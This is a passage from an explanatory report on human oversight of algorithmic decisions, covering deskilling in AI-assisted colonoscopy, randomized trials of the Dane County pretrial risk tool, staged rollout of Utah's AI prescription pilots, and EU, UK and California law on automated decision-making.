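A reviewer has to be able to judge a case without the algorithm. The call workers in Allegheny County had done so for years before they had the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Experienced people may also lose the skill once they have the algorithm's help.

The best-known evidence for such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look through the bowel for growths called polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible polyps on the video during the examination. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compared 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI, some in the three months before their centre introduced it and the rest in the three months after. The share in which they found at least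 one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

*Augmentation or erosion?* calls this an early signal and notes that the study was not randomised. The season, a longer trend or a change in the patients could have caused some of the fall. For example, once a centre has AI, its doctors may use it for patients in whom they expect to find something, leaving fewer adenomas to find in the patients examined without it. The fall remained after statistical adjustment, but adjustment can account only for recorded differences.

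A Norwegian trial then followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, and the table shows the share in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
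|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Neither group's detection rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before the AI was introduced, so the trial found no lasting loss or gain of skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before they had it (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 times in the Polish study. A moderate loss is therefore still possible for these experienced doctors, but one as large as in Poland is unlikely.

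Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other colonoscopies when they performed the unaided ones. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was marking polyps. If the Polish doctors carried that habit into examinations without AI, they may have been less watchful without having lost any skill. The experienced Norwegian doctors, who found no more polyps with AI than without it, may hardly have relied on it.

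The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. These doctors were also still learning, and an average of nearly two years had passed since their first colonoscopy in the trial, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss of skill. Doctors estimated polyp size by eye, and the mix of patients changed between phases. Pedersen and colleagues also mention a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced. That study lasted three years, so general improvement could have hidden a loss there too.

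The Polish doctors were already doing some work unaided, and their detection rate in that work still fell, so regular unaided work may not be enough to preserve skill. It does allow an organisation to notice a decline. The grant office could have each caseworker decide a random 5% of applications without the model, then check those decisions with full investigations. New caseworkers could start with unaided cases only. The office would have to track the results over a long period, because even a fall of six percentage points is hard to distinguish from chance in a few hundred cases.

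### Whether requiring review makes bad systems acceptable

Green reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that most of the evidence shows people can't provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies also do harm, because the promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm and shifts the blame for its errors to the staff who operate it.

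Green's main legal example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing defendants. The court was worried about errors and bias in the tool and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to use the scores if they aren't allowed to change any sentences, which is the only way they could improve sentencing.

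In Detroit, police arrested an innocent man after a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green argues that the chief and the software companies were more responsible, because they chose to use a system that the chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

Green wants agencies to explain in writing why an algorithm suits a decision, show evidence that the proposed human review works, and get approval through a public process before using the system. He would let an algorithm decide mostly alone if it has proved trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. He would ban some uses no matter how good the review is, because perfect reviewers would only make an unjust form of surveillance harder to oppose.

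From their study of Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that technical faults are always possible and that people who are free to contradict the software can limit the damage. Those who want to strengthen review can cite this evidence, but Green sets it against studies in which wrong algorithmic advice made experts' judgements worse. He considers it an open question how far better design could improve review, and suggests testing ideas such as cognitive forcing, training and written reasons for overrides.

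Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, accepts that human oversight is unreliable but thinks policy focuses too much on one person and one machine. In her view, professionals develop the judgement they need for oversight by working with others. A risk score that looks certain may discourage a caseworker from asking a colleague for a second opinion. Banks wants reviewers to have closer ties with each other, with the system's developers and with the people their decisions affect. Her essay is theoretical and does not test whether such ties help people catch more errors. One practical starting point would be for developers to read the reasons caseworkers give for overrides and correct the faults they reveal.

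Green's claim that review requirements make bad systems easier to adopt rests on examples, and the Cigna case supports it only in part. If the reporting is accurate, a doctor's signature made an automatic denial look like a medical judgement. But the promise that a medical director would decide also gave patients grounds to sue. Without that promise, Cigna could have automated the denials openly.

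Green and the defenders of review could agree to ask an organisation for evidence that its reviewers improve the results. The grant office had 200 errors before review and 218 after, so it could justify the review only by showing that its reviewers prevent the most serious errors.

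## Testing an arrangement and widening the algorithm's role in stages

A developer can run a new model on 10,000 old applications in an afternoon and report that it is right in 98% of them. That test doesn't measure how caseworkers will respond to the model's output. The grant office's new model makes 200 errors by itself, and review by caseworkers raises the total to 218, an increase the test would not have revealed. The old cases may also differ from new ones, since the office probably investigated doubtful applications more often.

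### Three arrangements on the same kind of case

To find out whether an algorithm helps, an organisation has to compare people alone, the algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm.

| Comparison | What the organisation learns |
|---|---|
| People with the algorithm against people alone | Whether the algorithm improves staff decisions |
| People with the algorithm against the algorithm alone | Whether staff improve on the algorithm |
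| People alone against the algorithm alone | Which should decide if only one of them can |

A test has to compare the software and staff on the same kind of cases. If the software handles pensioners with one source of income and staff handle the self-employed, error rates of 2% and 8% don't show which of them is better at either group.

Research on courts has often studied these questions separately. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) distinguishes how well risk scores predict behaviour, how they compare with human predictions, and how they change judges' decisions. The review finds that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

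### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants before trial and detains the other 300. Of those released, 140 commit a new offence. If the aim was to prevent new offences, those 140 releases were mistakes. But nobody knows how many of the 300 detained defendants would have offended if released, so the judge made somewhere between 140 errors, if all of them would have, and 440, if none would have.

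Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The decisions under study determine which outcomes anyone can observe. The employer and the grant office in the earlier examples have the same problem with the people they reject.

Testing an algorithm only on the released defendants doesn't solve the problem, because the judge did not choose them at random. The judge may have released people with long criminal records only when a relative in the courtroom offered to house them. If the data include defendants' records but not these offers, the algorithm will underestimate the risk of releasing the detained defendants with long records, even though its predictions look accurate for the released ones.

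Releasing defendants at random would reveal the missing outcomes, but no court could accept that. A court can instead choose at random the hearings in which the judge sees the algorithm's advice, and leave every decision to the judge.

### What random advice can reveal

Imagine 1,000 hearings without advice and 1,000 with it.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released, new offence | 140 | 125 |
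| Released, no new offence | 560 | 555 |
| Detained | 300 | 320 |

With advice, the judge made 15 fewer mistaken releases. The number of needless detentions is unknown in both groups, but we can infer how much it changed. Because chance decided which hearings had advice, each group should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge released five fewer of these people with advice, and so must have detained five more. The advice therefore did more harm than good if a needless detention is more than three times as bad as a mistaken release.

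Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, prove that this calculation works however judges make their decisions. It gives the difference in error rate between judges with and without advice, but not the total error rate of either.

It also can't fully show how the algorithm would do alone, since the algorithm decided none of the hearings. Where the algorithm agrees with the judge, the two are equally right or wrong. Where the judge released someone the algorithm would have detained, the person's later behaviour shows which was right. But where the judge detained someone the algorithm would have released, no one can observe what that person would have done if released, so researchers can only calculate a best and a worst case for the algorithm.

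### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran such an experiment with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses a person's age, current charge and criminal history to score the risks of missing a court date and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula combines the scores with local policies to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature, with no payment. The judge, who in Dane County is a court commissioner, doesn't have to follow the recommendation.

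From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judge and the lawyers on both sides received the PSA in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. Researchers then waited two years for outcomes. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the advice changed decisions. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% were released on a signature when the judge had the PSA, compared with 58% when the judge did not. Most of the difference came from the judge setting cash bail of $500 or less more often when given the PSA.

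The outcomes hardly changed. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

For the three-way comparison, Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. Judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 70% of hearings when they had not seen it and in 76% when they had. Seeing it did not significantly change their error rate, the number of mistaken releases, or the number of needless cash bail decisions.

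The PSA alone would have imposed cash bail needlessly more often than the judges did, with no clear difference in mistaken releases. In the 943 hearings without advice, the judge released 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and set cash bail for 89 whom it would have released. Nobody knows how those 89 would have behaved if released, and that alone means the difference between the PSA's error rate and the judge's could fall anywhere in a range of 19 percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow this range by using the hearings with advice and the defendants' records.

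So whether judges did better than the PSA depends partly on values. For new crime, the data clearly favour judges only if a needless cash bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. If the two are equally bad, the data are inconclusive. For violent crime, judges do better even if a needless cash bail decision is only 0.35 times as bad. The data didn't favour the PSA at any weighting the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

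The same records can test an algorithm that did not exist during the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Meta's language model Llama 3 the facts that the PSA uses and asked it to choose. It too would have imposed cash bail needlessly more often than the judges. Llama 3 is now an old model and was not given what the judges heard in court, so this result is weak evidence of what a current system could do with a full case file.

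Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons why the advice had no effect on outcomes. The PSA separated risky from safe defendants poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail also seems to have deterred almost nobody. They estimate that the bail decision would have changed the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a judge as right to set cash bail for anyone who would have offended after release on a signature, even if that person would also have offended under cash bail. A judge could therefore become much more accurate by this measure while preventing very few crimes. An organisation should check that its decisions can affect the outcome it cares about before it pays for better predictions.

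The trial also relied on assumptions that random assignment doesn't guarantee. Judges might have applied what they learned from the PSA in hearings without it, which would make the two groups look alike. Ben-Michael and colleagues restricted their analysis to first arrests partly to reduce this risk. They also assumed that advice could affect defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision, but defence lawyers received the PSA too, so some defendants may have heard about their scores.

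### Five stages

An organisation can widen an algorithm's role step by step and collect evidence at each one.

| Stage | What happens | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The algorithm processes live cases, but staff don't see its output | How staff will respond to it |
| Advice to a few users | Some staff see the output and decide | How the algorithm would do without them |
| Prior approval | The algorithm proposes a decision, and a person must approve it | Errors that the approver misses |
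| Later review | The algorithm's decision takes effect, and a person checks it soon after | Errors that the reviewer misses |
| Sampled checks | A person checks some of the decisions | Most rare errors |

Silent running tests the algorithm on today's forms and data feeds. In the grant office, a silent month would let staff discover, before any applicant got a wrong letter, that applicants report monthly income on the new form. Silent running also gives the office two independent answers to every application. The office can compare the accuracy of staff and software by investigating only the applications on which they disagree, about 97 in every 1,000 at the error rates assumed for blind second readings. To estimate how many applications both get wrong, the office must also investigate a sample of those on which they agree.

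When the office starts showing the advice, it should choose at random which caseworkers see it or which cases it covers. Volunteers may be keener or more skilled than their colleagues, which would make the software look more effective than it is. Choosing cases at random gives a precise comparison with few staff, but caseworkers may carry over what they learn from one case to the next. Choosing caseworkers at random reduces this problem but requires more of them.

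An office that only wants advice from the algorithm can stop at the second stage. Moving from prior approval to later review is the riskiest step, because errors then reach people before anyone checks the decisions. How much that matters depends on whether a later correction undoes the harm. A patient can stop using the wrong cream after a day, but a household that is wrongly refused a heating grant in January may be cold for weeks before a reviewer reverses the decision.

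### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that includes the last three of these stages. Nolla Health's software prescribes topical acne treatments to adults without an office visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the software uses facial images and structured clinical data, and can choose only among treatments approved in advance. Severe cases go to a doctor.

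In Utah's pilot of AI acne prescriptions, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The software then issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them daily up to the 500th patient. After that, physicians check a sample each week. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, counts prescriptions instead of patients, which would make the first two stages shorter if patients come back for refills. The pilot ends after a year.

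The company reports that, before the launch, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations. Agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy, since clinicians may accept a plausible treatment that they would not have chosen themselves. The first stage will probably still produce some disagreements. If clinicians disagree with 4% of prescriptions, the chance of no disagreement in 100 is below 2%. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which disagreements count as errors and how many are too many.

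The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm the software causes. It also allows the company to share data with state-vetted outside auditors, which would make an independent check possible.

### What 100 error-free cases establish

If an algorithm is wrong in a share *p* of cases, and its errors are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an error rate of 3%, the chance of no errors in 100 cases is 0.97^100, or just under 5%. So 100 error-free cases establish, at 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3%. For any large *n*, the upper limit on the error rate after *n* error-free cases is about 3/*n*.

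| Cases without an error | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In the grant office, a rate of 3% would mean 300 wrong decisions in 10,000. One error among the 100 raises the limit to about 4.7%, and two raise it to about 6.2%. The first 100 cases can still expose a bad system. The office's old model, which was wrong in 12.5% of cases, would almost certainly make at least one error in them. But a fault that seriously harms one patient in 1,000 has only a 10% chance of appearing in the first 100 patients and a 39% chance of appearing in the first 500.

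These limits assume that the checker notices every error. If a physician rushes through approvals and catches only 40% of the wrong prescriptions, finding no errors in 100 prescriptions shows only that the true error rate is below about 7.4%. Evaluators can estimate the catch rate for this correction by planting test cases with known errors.

The limits also apply only to cases like those tested. If ten of the first 100 patients have dark skin and the software makes no mistakes with them, its error rate for such patients could still be as high as 26%. Patients who try to trick the software may not appear among the first 100.

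Utah required more cases in an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the company's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. Counting each group separately makes sense, because a good record with asthma inhalers is weak evidence about diabetes drugs, but it also means that evidence accumulates slowly. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them.

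### When to step back

Before each stage, the organisation should write down what results would make it return to the previous one. Suppose the grant office checks 50 automatic decisions a week and expects an error rate of 2%, or an average of one error a week. It could return to the previous stage whenever it finds four or more errors in a week. At the expected rate, this rule would cause a false alarm about once a year. If the error rate rose to 10%, the rule would have a 75% chance of detecting the rise in the first week. A rise to 5% would take about four weeks to detect on average, so an office that needs to detect it sooner should check a larger sample.

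One sufficiently serious error should be enough for the office to step back a stage, whatever the error count. The office should also step back without waiting for errors if the mix of applications or scores shifts suddenly, if reviewers start missing planted mistakes, or if they describe the same fault in several override notes. When the software version, form or eligibility rules change, the office should return to silent running at least briefly, because the earlier results came from a different system.

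Returning to an earlier stage requires staff who can take on the work and someone with the authority to order the change. An office that dismissed its reviewers when it moved to sampled checks would have to choose between keeping a faulty algorithm and letting a backlog grow. In July 2026, Utah's medical board wanted the Doctronic pilot halted (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*), but the service was still taking requests in September. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The company's analysis found that clinicians' disagreements with the AI carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk, though outside testers found potential weaknesses that a hostile user could exploit. Regulators can read such a record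 as reassuring or as too thin, which is a reason to agree on the triggers for stepping back before the results come in.

### Keeping some cases for unaided people

Even after the last stage, a random share of cases should go to people who don't see the algorithm's output. These cases show whether staff are losing skill and keep the "people alone" part of the comparison up to date. Dane County gave up this comparison early. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that from January 2020 every eligible defendant in custody would have a PSA at the first hearing. The summary of the final results came four years later and reported no benefit.

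Cases must be assigned at random. If managers choose which cases go to unaided staff, they may pick the simple ones or those on which the software has already failed.

The grant office should fully investigate these cases, along with a random sample of those the algorithm decided. The random sample also deals with selective labels. If the office automatically refuses applicants whom the old model scored 0.05 but investigates 200 of them at random, it should find about ten eligible households. Finding 30 would show that a score of 0.05 no longer corresponds to a 5% chance of eligibility, which the office could not learn from the applications it approved.

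A small share is enough to catch large changes but not small ones. Suppose unaided staff are wrong in 8% of cases and the new arrangement in 6%. With 500 investigated cases from each, the estimated difference would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, too wide to show a two-point improvement. The office would need about 2,500 cases from each for an 80% chance of detecting it, which would take five years at 500 of each a year. The number of cases needed grows quickly for rarer outcomes, which is why the Swedish mammography trial needed more than 100,000 women.

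On 500 applications, unaided staff would make about 30 more errors than the new model. The full investigations would find those errors, and the office could correct them before the letters go out.

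## Where the law requires a human decision

The law may not allow the grant office to let software decide most applications, even if trials show that doing so would reduce errors. The main restriction in the European Union is Article 22 of its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right covers grant refusals but normally not film recommendations.

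Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data and other sensitive information. A public office would normally need an authorising law, because it has no contract with applicants and people who need heating may not feel free to refuse consent.

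### The SCHUFA ruling

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether having a person make the last decision is enough to avoid Article 22. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA gave the woman her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but it cited trade secrecy and would not disclose which facts it had used or how it had weighted them. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

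The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused loans to applicants with low scores.

The CJEU also considered who could explain the refusal. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about its logic. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give this information, and the bank generally could not, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score. The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains.

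In a later ruling, C-203/22, the Court held in February 2025 that organisations must describe the procedure and principles they actually applied in an automated decision, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). An organisation that wants to protect a trade secret must submit its claim to the competent authority or a court, and can't simply refuse to answer.

The SCHUFA ruling gives no percentage above which a score becomes a decision. The result rested on a factual finding about how banks behaved (commentary on Verfassungsblog, 2023). Another commentary, published by Mondaq, raises the question of what "draws strongly" means in practice.

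### When staff almost always follow the score

Suppose an EU version of the grant office buys its scores from an outside company. The office's caseworkers make the formal decisions, but they refuse 99% of applicants who score 0.05. The company's scoring then probably counts as a decision in its own right, which is unlawful unless an exception applies.

If the office runs the model itself, the argument about explanations is weaker, because the office can find out how its own model works. The question is then whether the caseworkers contribute enough that the decision is not "solely" automated. Rijo quotes 2017 guidelines in which EU data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review".

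The rate at which staff agree with a model can't by itself show whether they are making the decisions, because even perfect reviewers would rarely override a good model. An office that wants to show that its staff decide therefore needs other evidence, such as which documents they opened, how long they took and whether they caught planted errors. The CJEU did not have to say whether such evidence would have changed its answer.

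In the largest case here, no person was involved before the decision took effect. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently blocked those whose ratings stayed low. The authority began investigating after 171 French drivers complained. Its deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The temporary blocks are more instructive for designers, because drivers lost their Uber income during what a company might regard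 as a pause before the real decision.

### The UK rules since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. The change does not apply to earlier decisions.

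A UK organisation can now automate significant decisions without meeting one of the three EU exceptions. Under Article 22C, it must still give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the result.

Article 22B keeps tighter limits on automated decisions based even partly on sensitive data. Such decisions require either explicit consent or a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest. If the heating-grant form asks about chronic illness and the model uses the answer, these limits apply. The office could remove the answer from the model's inputs or have people decide those applications.

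Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, proposed more detailed criteria in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person should consider the data behind the decision, understand the system's logic and limitations, and have the authority and discretion to change the outcome. This has to happen in every case and before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of it. Applied to the grant office, the draft gives roughly these results:

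| What the office does | Solely automated? |
|---|---|
| Software refuses an application and sends the letter | Yes |
| A caseworker confirms each refusal without opening the file | Yes |
| Software sends the letter, and a person checks it the next day | Yes, because the check comes too late |
| A person checks one refusal in twenty before the letters go out | Yes, for the other nineteen |
| A trained caseworker reads the file and can change the answer before the letter goes out | No |
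| Software turns away applications that arrive after the closing date | Probably not a decision by the software, since it only applies a simple rule that staff have set |

Replacing prior approval with later review therefore changes how the law treats the decisions, and the office needs the four safeguards in place first. Checking a sample of cases helps the office measure errors, but it doesn't make the unchecked cases human decisions.

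The law firm Keystone Law says employers can either accept that a process is automated and apply the safeguards, or redesign it so that a person has a real role. An office can also divide its cases between the two approaches. The grant office could use all its review time on the 3,000 uncertain applications and openly treat the other 7,000 as automated. If it spread the same hours over all 10,000 and called every decision human, it might fail the test of meaningful involvement and have no safeguards in place.

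The criteria could still change. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, the ICO listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The law firm Edwin Coe expects a statutory code of practice to follow. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) also reported evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, took up the same issue in September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes its conclusion that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in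 the time available.

The committee's standard of independence is demanding. Physicians in the heart-sound experiment often deferred to a failing AI even after recording their own judgement, so an office that took the standard literally might have to use blind readings, at least for serious decisions.

The committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), also recommends a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator, though its recommendations are not law. It objects that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to find faults.

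### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

A decision with real human involvement falls outside Article 22, even if an algorithm strongly influenced it. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, noted that many risks of discrimination are similar for fully and partly automated decisions. Staff may follow a computer's advice because it seems infallible, or to reduce their own responsibility.

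The EU's AI Act covers part of this gap, because its rules for high-risk systems don't depend on who formally decides. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for essential public benefits. Article 6 exempts some systems that don't materially influence decisions, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts an Annex III system that profiles people. An EU grant office's scoring model would therefore probably be high-risk even if caseworkers made every decision.

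Article 14 requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column lists what each could mean in the grant office.

| What overseers must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions | Staff see error rates for self-employed applicants, and an alert when average reported income drops |
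| Stay aware of automation bias | Training includes convincing but wrong recommendations |
| Interpret the output correctly | Staff know that about 70% of applicants scored 0.70 are eligible |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Changing an answer takes no more clicks than confirming it |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | A named manager can halt all automatic letters the same day |

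The provider builds some of these measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to implement. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. Oversight can therefore fail even when the provider supplies a good override button, for example if the deployer gives staff only ninety seconds per case.

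Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly requires that people can intervene, not that they decide each case. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. For other systems, whether a person has to decide depends on the GDPR and on national law.

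None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1744 made this change without altering the oversight duties. Other high-risk systems, mainly AI in regulated products, have until August 2028. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) also says the Act takes full effect in 2028.

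Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and says that the EU has only gained time. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, objects instead that nobody explains how companies should provide a competent and empowered overseer or how anyone will enforce the requirement. Under the Act, a deployer can give staff formal authority and then judge them by how fast they work, as Debby Day says Cigna did with its doctors.

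### Denials and dismissals in California

Some US states reserve certain decisions for people. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) has applied to health insurers since January 2025. An insurer may use software to help review requests for treatment, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

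SB 1120 requires more than a doctor's signature, because it specifies what the doctor has to consider. Doctors who denied claims in 1.2 seconds without opening the file, as ProPublica reported of Cigna, could not meet that requirement. The law still allows insurers to approve treatment automatically.

From 1 July 2027, a newer California law will bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). If they rely primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate its output before anyone acts on it.

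In a 2018 letter cited in the article, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it fired people automatically and said that supervisors could override the process. Letting supervisors override the process would not be enough to comply with the new law.

SmarterArticles questions the value of corroboration when the person has only the machine's own numbers. A manager can confirm from those numbers that a worker scanned fewer parcels than the target, but would have to speak to the worker or check the maintenance log to discover that the scanner was broken.

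### Protection or a signature

People affected by a decision have good reasons to want a human to make it. They can tell that person things that aren't on the form, and someone is accountable for the result. They also get a human decision without having to complain first, whereas a right to contest an automated decision helps only the few who use it, as with appeals at Cigna.

The opposing view is that people often merely sign off on the decisions the law requires them to make, and that requiring a human decision can reduce accuracy. Green's review found that people mostly can't provide the oversight that such policies require. Fact-checkers who decided every case were 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the best mix of human and algorithmic decisions.

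A person can also be present without having any choice. In *De la pantomime du contrôle humain*, Guillaud (2026) retells an experience the researcher Antonio Aloisi had at an airport, where an airline's algorithm had overbooked a flight. Two seats were left, and staff gave them to the first two people on the waiting list without considering anyone's circumstances. Aloisi describes the human there as only a spokesperson for the algorithm.

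The size of the downside of protection depends on which decisions the law reserves for people. The table uses the grant office's first model and assumes that the office's reviewers are wrong about 8% of eligible applicants and 8% of ineligible ones.

| Arrangement | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything, or staff sign whatever it recommends | 500 | 750 | 1,250 |
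| Model decides the 7,000 clear cases, people the other 3,000 | 336 | 254 | 590 |
| Model approves the 3,000 scored 0.95, people decide the rest | 152 | 558 | 710 |
| People decide everything | 380 | 420 | 800 |

The split of 7,000 and 3,000 produces the fewest errors. If the law requires a person to make every refusal, the office must use the third or fourth arrangement. The third produces 120 more errors than the split, but fewer than half as many wrongful refusals. If a person must make the approvals as well, reviewers would wrongly refuse 228 eligible households that the model would have approved. In this example, a rule like California's, which requires a person only for harmful decisions, protects applicants better than a rule that requires one for every decision.

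That protection depends on genuine review of 7,000 applications instead of 3,000, which takes almost 1,170 hours at ten minutes each. If the office has only 500 hours, its reviewers may not keep their error rate at 8%. If they end up just signing the software's refusals, all 200 eligible households scored 0.05 still lose the grant. These households may then be worse off than under open automation, because an office that regards its refusals as human decisions has no reason to offer the four UK safeguards. They might never learn that software had in effect refused them, or that they could ask a person to look again.

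## When an AI agent should stop and ask

The grant office's model is used to answer one question about each application. An AI agent, by contrast, is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task by taking actions, such as opening files, searching the web or sending messages. Suppose a caseworker tells an agent to "sort out the missing documents" for an application. The agent reads the file, finds that the landlord's letter is missing, looks up the landlord in a register, writes to him, extends the applicant's deadline and updates the record. The agent makes all the decisions that follow from the caseworker's one request. Some of them, such as opening the file, hardly matter, but others can do irreversible harm, for example if the letter mentions the applicant's income and goes to the wrong landlord.

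The designer has to choose which cases go to a person and which steps within a task need a person's permission. A step where the agent must wait for permission is called an approval point.

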